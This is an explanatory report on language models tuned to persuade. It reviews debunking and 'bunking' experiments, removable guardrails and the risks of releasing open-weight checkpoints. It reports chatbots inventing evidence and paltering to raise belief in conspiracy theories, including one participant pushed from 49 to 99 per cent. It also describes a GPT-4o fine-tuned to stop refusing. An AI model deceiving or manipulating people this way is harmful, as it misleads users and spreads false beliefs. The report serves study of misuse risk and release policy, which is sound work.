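# Language models tuned to persuade: the risk of misuse and whether publishing their checkpoints adds to it

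## What is a persuasion-tuned language model, and what does publishing its checkpoint change?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage, a word or part of a word at a time. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. The developers of a persuasion-tuned language model have taken a further step to make its messages change more minds. They may have good reasons. A health charity, for example, might want a chatbot that can talk worried parents out of a false belief about vaccines. But someone else could try to make the same model argue for the false belief, and if its developers have put it online for anyone to download, they have no reliable way to stop that.

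### Weights, checkpoints and tuning

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and during training an algorithm adjusts them whenever the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides training into two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its general command of language and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training adapts the model to a purpose and needs much less computing power.

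A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, saved at some point in this process as one or more files. Copying those files copies the model, but not the whole product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing, and systems of this kind often include a filter that blocks harmful requests and replies. Some of a product's guardrails (the training and filters that make it refuse or limit harmful requests) are therefore outside the weights, and a person who downloads a checkpoint does not get them.

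Persuasion tuning is a form of post-training, so whoever does it starts from a model that somebody else has already paid to build. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods in experiments where nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot. The first was fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. The researchers took 9,270 conversations in which a model had been unusually convincing and adjusted the weights so that the model would imitate them. The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores candidate replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model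 scored highest.

Fine-tuning changes a chatbot's weights, so a published checkpoint includes the tuning. Choosing among replies leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. The added persuasive skill is in the reward model, so someone who downloaded only the chatbot would get nothing new. In this case the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had tuned through OpenAI's service, so they did not have its weights and could not have published them.

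Another method trains a model on pairs of arguments. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an open model with eight billion weights in several stages, including fine-tuning on claims matched with arguments. In the last stage, they showed it two arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had persuaded readers more. They tested the results on 835 Americans, using ten political topics.

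Both teams measured persuasion as a change in stated opinion, which is a stricter test than asking readers whether a text seems convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues compared average agreement with a statement between people who had argued with the chatbot and people who had not. An effect of nine points means that the first group ended up, on average, nine percentage points closer to the chatbot's side.

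### Three kinds of fact-checking system

Much of the work on correcting false beliefs goes under the name of automated fact-checking, which covers three rather different machines.

A classifier takes a claim and returns a label. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tests whether language models can sort claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian into categories such as "refuted" and "not enough evidence". The models in that study could write an essay if asked, but they are classifiers there because their task is to label claims, which produces no argument.

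In *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation*, Russo, Kaszefski-Yaschuk and colleagues (2023) built a dataset for training models to write corrections. It contains about 12,000 pairs of a claim and a short reply explaining what is wrong or right about it, drawn from articles by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. A language model rewrote the claims as social media posts, most of them angry, frightened or otherwise emotional, and rewrote the replies to be polite and empathetic. Two human editors corrected the drafts. Three people then ranked the output of models trained on this material. For emotional posts, they preferred the models trained on the social media style (average ranks of 1.75 and 1.80, where 1 is best) to the model trained on Full Fact's drier prose (2.00). Three judges is a very small panel, and the study did not test whether the replies changed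 a believer's mind. The ethics statement presents the dataset only as a means of countering disinformation, that is, false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, but each pair also contains a claim, possibly a false one, rewritten to resemble a real post.

The third machine is a chatbot that argues with a believer over several turns. Unlike a ready-made correction, it can respond to the particular reasons a person gives. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested such chatbots at both "debunking", or arguing against a conspiracy theory, and "bunking", the researchers' word for arguing in favour of one.

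Only the generator and the chatbot write persuasive text. Someone with a classifier might use it to find claims it fails to flag, but would still have to write the propaganda. The argument for keeping persuasive checkpoints private therefore does not apply to classifiers, and a policy that treated all fact-checking models alike would needlessly restrict many tools.

### Closed and open-weight access

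Developers can give people access to a model in two basic ways. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and users send it text and receive text back. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones.

| Property | Closed model | Open-weight model |
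|---|---|---|
| Broader access | The developer decides who may use it and can close accounts | Anyone who finds a copy can use it, given the hardware and the skill |
| Greater customisability | Users can alter it only in the ways the service offers | Users can retrain it, shrink it or merge it with other models |
| Local use | Every request goes to the developer's servers | Users can run it on their own machines and send text to nobody |
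| Release that cannot be undone | The developer can restrict or withdraw it | Existing copies stay in circulation |
| Weak monitoring | The developer can watch for misuse | The developer sees nothing by default |

The distinction between open and closed models is less sharp than it looks in the table. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them. Companies that rent out computers for running open models know which models they host, and a developer could ask them to watch for misuse. But restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA 1, which Meta had meant for a limited group but which leaked in March 2023.

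Each property helps honest and dishonest users alike. A fact-checking group that handles private messages from the public may be unable to send them to an American company's servers, but it can run an open-weight model locally. Local use also suits someone running an influence operation (a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion) who doesn't want to leave a record with OpenAI or Google. The last two rows of the table matter most for a persuasion-tuned model. A developer who learns that a campaign is using its closed model can shut the accounts right away, but it may never learn of a campaign that uses its open-weight model.

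A model with open weights may still refuse harmful requests. Sallami, Chang and Aïmeur (2024), in *From Deception to Detection*, asked seven models of that period to write fake news promoting various prejudices. Three open-weight models always complied. Google's Gemma 1.1, whose weights anyone could download, always refused, as did the closed model GPT-4. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such guardrails as "relatively easy to remove", so they last only as long as whoever holds the weights wants to keep them.

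### Should developers publish?

Researchers who build tools against disinformation now face this question in their own work. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (Upravitelev, Solopova et al., 2026) describes a method to help journalists find texts that push a given storyline, such as the idea that carbon dioxide is harmless because plants feed on it. Such texts often share hardly any words, so a language model writes ten imaginary examples of the storyline, which are then used to search a collection for similar real texts. The method works fairly well. On a scale where 1 means that every relevant text ranks above all the others, a version using the standard Gemma 3 model scored 0.468, against 0.299 for a search without the invented examples. Gemma refused none of the 170 requests.

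The tool writes climate disinformation in order to find it, so a model that wrote it better might well find more. Upravitelev and colleagues acknowledge that their method could encourage others to fine-tune models to write disinformation. They used only models already available to the public, and they leave to future work whether developers should release models tuned to generate disinformation and, if so, how to control the release.

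Other researchers have made different choices about what to release. *Fact-Enhanced Synthetic News Generation* (2020), on a news-writing model called FactGen, planned to publish the code but share the checkpoints only for academic use. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can give a model an unintended political slant, released its training data but withheld the tuned weights to limit misuse. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), which tests defences against web pages written to mislead AI search tools, requires users to acknowledge that its protective model is for defensive research before they can access it. By contrast, *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) promised to release everything trained for the study, because the hosted service it used no longer offered the underlying model for training and nobody could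 otherwise reproduce the results.

The argument against publishing a persuasion-tuned checkpoint needs six premises.

1. A model tuned to argue people out of false beliefs can also argue them into false beliefs.
2. Tuning makes a model noticeably more persuasive than it was before.
3. A propagandist who downloads the checkpoint gains something that closed models, other open models and older tools do not already offer at a similar cost.
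4. Propagandists would use that gain, and it would make their campaigns more effective.
5. After release, the developer can neither recall the checkpoint nor see who is using it.
6. The resulting harm would outweigh the good that publication does.

If all six premises hold, the developer should keep the checkpoint private. The defenders' argument that publishing leaves the public better protected depends on four premises.

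1. Propagandists already have capable models, and withholding one more checkpoint will not take those away.
2. People who counter disinformation need weights in order to study machine persuasion, train detectors (programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text) and run corrections themselves.
3. Access to closed models does not meet that need.
4. Once the weights are public, defenders gain at least as much from them as attackers do.

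*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that restrictions on open weights may undermine the safety they are meant to protect. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) objects that a closed model passes text through hidden steps, so a researcher cannot be sure what produced the answer. The example of detectors appears in Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a web summary of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. FactGen's makers likewise proposed using their checkpoint to detect synthetic news, much as the makers of Grover, an earlier news generator, had done.

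Experiments can test whether a model that corrects falsehoods can also spread them by having the same model do both. The study of bunking found that leading models could raise belief in conspiracy theories when told to mislead, and that debunking had no built-in advantage in its average effect on belief. But those models were following instructions, and nobody had tuned them to debunk. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) offers closer evidence because it tested a tuned model. After fine-tuning on harmless persuasive text, a small open model argued for 4 per cent of plainly harmful claims, up from zero. That rise is small, and it reflects how often the model tried to persuade, not whether anyone believed it.

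Comparisons of tuned and untuned models test the second premise, that tuning makes a model more persuasive. The third premise concerns what Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. Cost models and comparisons with those tools test this premise. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could tune small open models into strong persuaders. Their warning supports the second premise but weakens the third, because propagandists who can tune a model themselves have less need for a published checkpoint.

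The main evidence on what propagandists would do with such a model comes from exposed propaganda campaigns, which are a biased sample because investigators can describe only the operations they catch. The claim that a release cannot be undone hardly needs an experiment, since anyone who downloads the file can keep a copy. Whether the harm outweighs the good depends partly on how much one values free research, which measurement cannot settle.

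On the defenders' side, trials of detectors and of machine-written corrections show what open weights are useful for and whether closed models would have worked as well. The defenders' first premise depends on the same facts as the third premise against publishing, namely what attackers already have. If plenty of equally persuasive open models exist, one more is of little help to a propagandist, but withholding it also does little harm to a fact-checker, who could use the others instead.

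## Can a model that corrects false beliefs also spread them?

The dataset of emotional posts and polite replies in the previous section comes from a longer project on "verdict generation", the automatic writing of short texts that explain why a claim is true or false. Russo's doctoral thesis, *Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era* (2026), brings that project together. Russo wants the replies to persuade as well as inform. Russo argues that a bare "false" label can leave people more attached to a claim, so a reply should explain the verdict, match the tone of the person who posted the claim and show some empathy, in the hope of making that person less defensive. Russo also concedes that somebody could use the same building blocks to write persuasive disinformation or evade detection systems.

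A system that corrects false beliefs usually has a way of finding facts, a model that writes, some training in how to write, and perhaps a check on the result. Some of these parts would be more useful than others to someone who wants to spread false beliefs.

### Which parts work in both directions

The writing model is the easiest part to reuse. Russo's earlier systems took a claim and a fact-checker's article, and summarised the article as a reply to the claim. The model worded the reply using facts from the article, so the reply could be no more accurate than the article.

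Training in style also carries over from correcting false beliefs to spreading them. *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2023) describes MisinfoCorrect, a model that answers false posts about COVID-19 vaccines. It was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Replies earned rewards for politeness, fluency, relevance and refuting the post. The first three are also useful for spreading falsehoods. The reward for refutation doesn't necessarily favor truth either, since a reply can contradict an accurate post as firmly as a false one. It taught MisinfoCorrect to counter misinformation because the posts in its training data were false.

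There is some evidence that this kind of fine-tuning teaches style more than substance. In *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking*, Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024) tested systems that search a collection of documents before they write. Three volunteers compared pairs of replies for effectiveness, information and empathy. They preferred the fine-tuned models for emotional fit, but models that had seen one example or none for informativeness. Three people are too few to settle the matter, but if the result holds, tuning improved emotional fit, which a propagandist could use unchanged.

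The data can also be useful both for correcting false beliefs and for spreading them. Russo and colleagues required the corrections in their dataset to be true, but not the claims. When the language model made up details while rewriting a claim, the editors could keep them because they made the post more convincing. In one case the model turned "almost 300" people under 18 into "291 young people", which made the imaginary author look well informed. The claims also needed far less editing. On a scale where 0 means no changes and anything above 0.4 means that writing from scratch would have been about as quick, the emotional claims scored 0.059 and the replies to them 0.318. The editors spent part of the extra effort on stock phrases and political appeals, and part on invented facts. Someone who wanted only the claims could have skipped nearly all of this extra work.

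*Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* (2024) describes a system that first collects scientific documents relevant to a misleading claim and then uses them to write a polite refutation. If someone asked it to refute a true claim, such as that the measles vaccine prevents measles, most of the documents it retrieved would support the claim, and the model would have little to build a refutation on. A propagandist would have to remove the search or supply a different collection of documents, and either change would remove what made the original system trustworthy.

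Checks on the finished answer are even easier to leave out. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) puts them in the program around the model, not in its weights. The model judges a claim against passages from a search, and an ordinary program decides whether to accept the judgement. It accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model found at least one passage that supports that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If the passages disagree, the verdict must report the conflict. When the claim is about what somebody said, a second request to a model tests whether the passages establish the speaker, the statement and the time. A verdict that fails any of these tests becomes "not enough information".

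A developer can also train a preference for accuracy into the model's weights. That would hinder anyone who wanted the model to lie, at least until they removed that preference with further training. Researchers have to test the model on people to find out how much the preference hinders such users and how well the model persuades people when it lies.

### The debunking experiments of 2024

The best-known experiments of this kind tested only whether a model could correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed in and their evidence for it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, and rated it again. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. The model received each person's reasons and an instruction to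 "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound. Belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though by less (5.8 points). A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary for journalists.

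The exact figures are now under review. In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the study, summarised in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had not applied their screening rules consistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. They report that a corrected analysis gives results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* has been evaluating that analysis. In the corrected data, which they deposited in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the main analyses cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and the average reduction is still about 20 per cent. The effects of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original analysis.

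A replication by other researchers is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the same team. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Follow-up studies, several by members of the original team, have tried to find out why these conversations change people's beliefs. The novelty of talking to a machine does not seem to explain it, because in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the effect persisted when participants believed the AI was human. The effect also does not depend on one way of running the conversation. *Just the facts* varied the dialogues across eight groups, with 1,297 people in total, and found a similar effect in most groups.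 *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. One version of the chatbot tailored its information to the person and another appealed to the person's values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has extended the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories and attributes the original effect mainly to the factual content of the replies.

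The method also seems to work on theories that have just appeared. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) reports that chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched.

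If chatbots persuade mainly with facts, a propagandist's chatbot might run out of things to say when arguing for a false theory, because there is less good evidence for it. But people can't check much during a conversation, so invented facts may persuade them just as well as real ones.

### Telling the model to argue for the theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests the two possibilities in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. The paper is the July 2026 revision of the bunking study in the previous section, which first appeared in January under a different title.

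Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people whose belief was between 25 and 75 on the 0-to-100 scale, so that everyone's belief had room to rise or fall. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, both chatbots were also allowed to invent evidence. Participants could send up to ten messages and typically sent four or five.

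Choosing undecided people makes the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. But it also limits what the results can show. A person who goes from 50 to 64 has leaned towards a theory, which is a much smaller change than a sceptic becoming a believer, and the experiments included no firm sceptics. The participants came from a commercial survey marketplace, and their average age in the first two experiments was 59. They had also agreed to discuss the theory with a chatbot, which few people scrolling through social media would do.

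The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had fine-tuned so that it almost never refused requests. Promotion raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The difference was about 1.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.95 to 4.01), so chance could easily explain it. The interval also makes a large advantage for either promotion or debunking unlikely.

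The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's guardrails, which made almost no difference. The model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, the same share as the altered version. It raised belief by 11.9 points when promoting the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when debunking it. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99 per cent confident.

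That case is extreme, and shifts that large were more common with debunking. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent in the promotion group. Promotion tended to persuade many people that the theory might be true, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. Which effect matters more depends on the propagandist's aim. Many small shifts could be very useful to someone trying to spread doubt about an election result.

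Participants also rated the promoting chatbot more highly. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, against 5.14 for the debunking chatbot, and 4.11 out of 5 for the strength of its arguments, against 3.84. They found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that participants rated it higher because its material was more surprising and it agreed with something they already half believed. The second experiment produced similar ratings. One sentence in the paper, which pools all four experiments, says the debunking chatbot was rated higher, but this contradicts the abstract, the discussion and the figures for the individual experiments, which are more reliable.

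Researchers at Penn State University found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

### A rule against lying

In the third experiment, the researchers kept the standard GPT-4o but no longer allowed it to invent evidence, instructing it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 10.98 points. Promotion raised belief by only 4.55 points, a little over a third of its effect in the second experiment.

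To check whether GPT-4o had followed the new instruction, the researchers used an AI model with live web access to rate the accuracy of its claims. When promoting, the standard model made false claims 22.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent under the new instruction. This suggests that GPT-4o could distinguish fairly well between its true and untrue arguments, and that its earlier falsehoods were not simply mistakes.

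Part of the drop in persuasion came from the 14.8 per cent of promotion conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory. It often began to give accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. But the rule also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory as asked. In those conversations, promotion had 64 per cent of the effect it had without the rule. The researchers had not registered a separate plan for this experiment in advance and treat its results as exploratory.

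A chatbot can obey a rule against false statements and still mislead people. Psychologists use the word "paltering" for deceiving people with true statements. For example, a chatbot might point out that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, and leave the participant to conclude that aircraft trails are probably another such experiment. The first claim is true, but it is very weak evidence for the second. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues distinguish between the truth of each claim in an argument and the truth of its conclusion.

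There were signs that the model paltered, or misled people with true statements, even when it was free to lie. In the most accurate quarter of the promotion conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the average for all conversations. Under the truth rule, the corresponding rise was 5.1 points. These comparisons were not part of the original plan, and the accurate conversations may have been about more plausible theories. But they suggest that a fact-checker could examine a persuasive text sentence by sentence and find nothing wrong with it. The automatic checks on correction systems have the same weakness, because they test whether a passage supports a claim but not whether the writer has left something out.

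### Four newer models

The fourth experiment assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most capable available at the time. All four ran with their developers' default safety settings and were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows how each model did when instructed to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote | Change in belief (points) | Claims rated false |
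|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, guardrails removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, true arguments only | 85.2% | +4.55 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Three of the four newer models readily promoted conspiracy theories and shifted belief further than GPT-4o had. They were also better at debunking, lowering belief by 17.1 points (Claude), 18.5 (Grok) and 25.3 (Gemini). Better arguments may not explain all of the gain, because the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation as the standard GPT-4o, the conversations lasted longer, and the participants were about ten years younger.

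Claude had the smallest share of false claims of the three models and raised belief the most, while Gemini had the largest share and raised it the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the evidence that a model can mislead people without saying much that is false.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused in another 15.6 per cent. Belief fell by 14 points in the promotion group as a whole. The researchers had given the model no rule about truthful arguments, so this behaviour came from OpenAI's training and safeguards. A developer can evidently build a model that is good at correcting conspiracy theories and, at least under an ordinary instruction, very reluctant to spread them. But the experiment used only one set of instructions for promoting the theory and one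 for arguing against it, and it did not test how well GPT-5.2 would resist repeated attempts to get round its guardrails.

The first premise in the case against publishing, that a debunking model can also argue for false beliefs, is therefore true of some models and much less true of others. The developer of a closed model can decide whether it will argue for them. People who run an open-weight model can remove a truth rule and may be able to train away a reluctance like GPT-5.2's.

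### Undoing the damage

Leaving participants with new false beliefs would have been unethical, so after the promotion conversations the researchers told them that the chatbot might have used made-up information, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99 per cent confidence in the chemical spraying theory finished at 10 per cent.

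So a false belief that a chatbot has just created is not especially hard to remove. But the conditions for correcting it were very good. The correction came immediately, went to every participant in the promotion group, and opened with an admission that the first chatbot might have deceived them. The second chatbot could also see the whole earlier conversation, including the first one's secret instructions. A fact-checker who comes across a victim of a real campaign three weeks later has none of these advantages.

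The correction also means that nobody knows how long the effect of promotion would have lasted. The effect of debunking persisted for two months in the 2024 study, but it would be hard to measure how long promotion lasts without leaving people misinformed for weeks.

### What people would post

The fourth experiment also measured what participants would pass on to others. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. None of the posts went online. Five language models rated whether each post argued for or against the theory. One of the researchers checked a sample of 150 by hand and agreed with the models on the direction 87 per cent of the time.

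Debunking cut the share of participants who would publish a post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would publish one against it by 22.2. Promotion had a much smaller effect. The share who would publish a post in favour rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 after Grok, both just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and by about 4 after Gemini, which chance could easily explain. It fell by 20.8 points after conversations with GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 had mostly debunked the theory instead.

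In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking moved posts about three times as far as promotion did. The paper also gives a ratio of 28 to 1 for all conversations, but much of that difference comes from GPT-5.2's refusals, which are weak evidence of how people respond to propaganda.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people may come to believe something and still not want to post it because they are more careful in public. Sharing something false can damage their reputation, so a chatbot that raises their belief from 50 to 65 may still leave them too unsure to share it, while one that raises doubts gives them a reason not to. In support of this, the gap between debunking and promotion was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction.

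Another possible explanation is that people simply become more cautious the second time they write about a conspiracy theory. That drift would make debunking look stronger than it is and promotion look weaker. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had no control group that wrote two posts with a neutral conversation in between. The researchers left one out because earlier control groups had hardly changed their beliefs, but posts might change more than beliefs do. On the published averages, if the drift were about eight percentage points, the true effects of debunking and promotion would be roughly equal for Claude and Grok.

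The posts were also imaginary, though the researchers cite earlier work in which people's stated willingness to share things predicted reasonably well what they actually shared. The result applies to ordinary people deciding what to say under their own names. An influence operation that runs its own accounts doesn't need readers to repost anything, and it has no reputation to lose.

### From instructions to tuning

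None of these experiments took a model already tuned to debunk and turned it round.

The first one comes closest, since FAR.AI had fine-tuned its version of GPT-4o to stop it refusing. That version was about as persuasive as the standard model in both directions, so stopping a model from refusing need not make it less persuasive. But the fine-tuning made the model less accurate even when it was debunking, when 11.8 per cent of its claims were false, against 4.5 per cent for the standard model. Belief still fell by about the same amount with both versions, so their effect on participants would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

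Tuning a model to debunk false theories might also make it better at promoting them. If the tuning mostly taught it to respond to a person's reasons, keep a friendly tone and supply plenty of relevant detail, those skills would help it argue the other side. But if the tuning also taught it to stick to the evidence, the model might drift back into debunking when told to promote a false theory, as GPT-4o sometimes did under the truth rule. Researchers could test this by measuring how well an open model argues each side, tuning it only on debunking, and then measuring both again.

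## How much persuasive power does tuning add, and can small open models gain it?

Tuning can make a small open model noticeably more persuasive, but in the largest experiments so far, the method that worked did not change the model's weights. Hackenburg and colleagues, who studied ordinary political opinions rather than false beliefs, found that training a model to imitate successful conversations made almost no difference. Using a reward model to select each reply made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger closed one.

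### How the experiments worked

Most of the team came from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments with 19 models and 707 statements about British politics. One statement was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Each participant answered three questions about one statement on scales from 0 to 100, explained their view, talked to a model, and answered the same questions again. The control group talked to a model about something harmless, such as dogs or office work.

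The published total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once. The participants came from 42,357 accounts on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose the model, its tuning, the persuasion strategy in its instructions and whether it received personal information about the participant. This let them estimate each factor's effect. The sample did not match the British population, though weighting the results by age, sex and education changed little. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods should carry over to other groups better than absolute effect sizes. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which methods work than about how many points a real campaign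 would gain.

### Imitating conversations and choosing replies

The researchers tried both tuning methods on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, in a small version with 8 billion weights and a large one with 405 billion.

To get examples of successful persuasion for Llama to imitate, the researchers took the conversations from the first experiment and discarded those with the weaker models. They predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, age, politics and other characteristics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They then trained Llama to write as the chatbot had in those conversations. On average this added 0.26 points to the persuasive effect, which chance could easily explain.

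One possible reason is that the selection picked out persuadable people as well as persuasive arguments. Someone may move 30 points because the chatbot argued well, or because they had hardly thought about the subject before, and a model gains nothing from copying transcripts of the second kind. The untuned Llama also had instructions to persuade, so it may already have been doing much of what it could learn from the transcripts.

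To train the reward model, the researchers truncated each conversation from the first experiment after every turn and had GPT-4o predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. GPT-4o also had to predict the participant's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped stop it from simply memorising the training examples.

In the second experiment, letting the reward model choose among 12 drafts added 2.32 points to Llama's average effect of 7.3, an increase of almost a third. The small Llama drew the most attention because it rose from about 6 points to about 9, as Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper. It had caught up with the closed GPT-4o of August 2024, which scored 8.5 in the same experiment, and with the untuned large Llama, which scored 8.1. But it was still well behind GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest large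 model and the best closed model available, which scored 11.4 without any persuasion tuning.

Choosing the draft that a reward model scores highest should work only if the drafts differ in persuasiveness and the scores correlate with it. Suppose that the drafts' persuasiveness has a standard deviation of σ points and a correlation of ρ with the scores. If both follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 12 drafts will beat the average draft by about 1.63 × ρ × σ points. Writing more drafts adds little, since 20 drafts raise the multiplier only to 1.87.

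The closed models gained much less from the reward model. In the second experiment, it made no difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on average (−0.08 points). In the third, with 20 drafts per turn, it added 0.80 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also consider their results a lower limit, because all the drafts in a turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A reward model that could also choose between strategies might add more.

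### What a published checkpoint would contain

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make even a tiny, freely available model "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems", but this is true only if "fine-tuning" includes training a separate model to choose its replies. Fine-tuning Llama itself made it almost no more persuasive. The small Llama model that matched GPT-4o had a specially trained GPT-4o choosing every reply, so although Llama could run on a laptop, the complete system depended on OpenAI's computers. A propagandist using the same arrangement would send every conversation to OpenAI, which could notice and close the account.

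Publishing the Llama checkpoint trained on successful conversations would seem to pose little danger. A propagandist who downloaded it could expect about a quarter of a point more persuasion than from an untuned version, if there was any gain at all. The share of its claims that were accurate also rose by 4.89 percentage points after this training.

The reward model would be much more useful to a propagandist, but OpenAI holds its weights. To build a replacement, someone would need an open model to train and many conversations in which people had stated their opinions before and after. It is unknown how well an open model would work as a reward model. The conversations are harder to get than the model; the researchers collected theirs in an experiment with 29,560 participants. According to the paper, they have put their aggregated data and analysis code online but withheld the raw conversations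 to protect participants' privacy. The paper's statement on data and materials doesn't list the tuned Llama checkpoints or the reward model as available.

This weakens the team's warning that people with limited computing power could turn small open models into strong persuaders, because the computing is cheap but the data are expensive. A government could pay for a similar experiment, but a small group of activists or fraudsters probably could not. Publishing tens of thousands of such conversations with their opinion scores might help a propagandist more than publishing a tuned chatbot.

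A developer could, however, use the reward model to train the chatbot. The reward model would compare drafts during training rather than during a conversation, and the chatbot would learn to write more like the drafts that scored higher. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues used a similar principle when they trained models on pairs of arguments. After such training, the chatbot's first draft should be more persuasive, and anyone who downloaded the checkpoint could use the more persuasive chatbot without a reward model or the original data. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, so we cannot tell from their experiments how much of the 2.32 points this training would reproduce.

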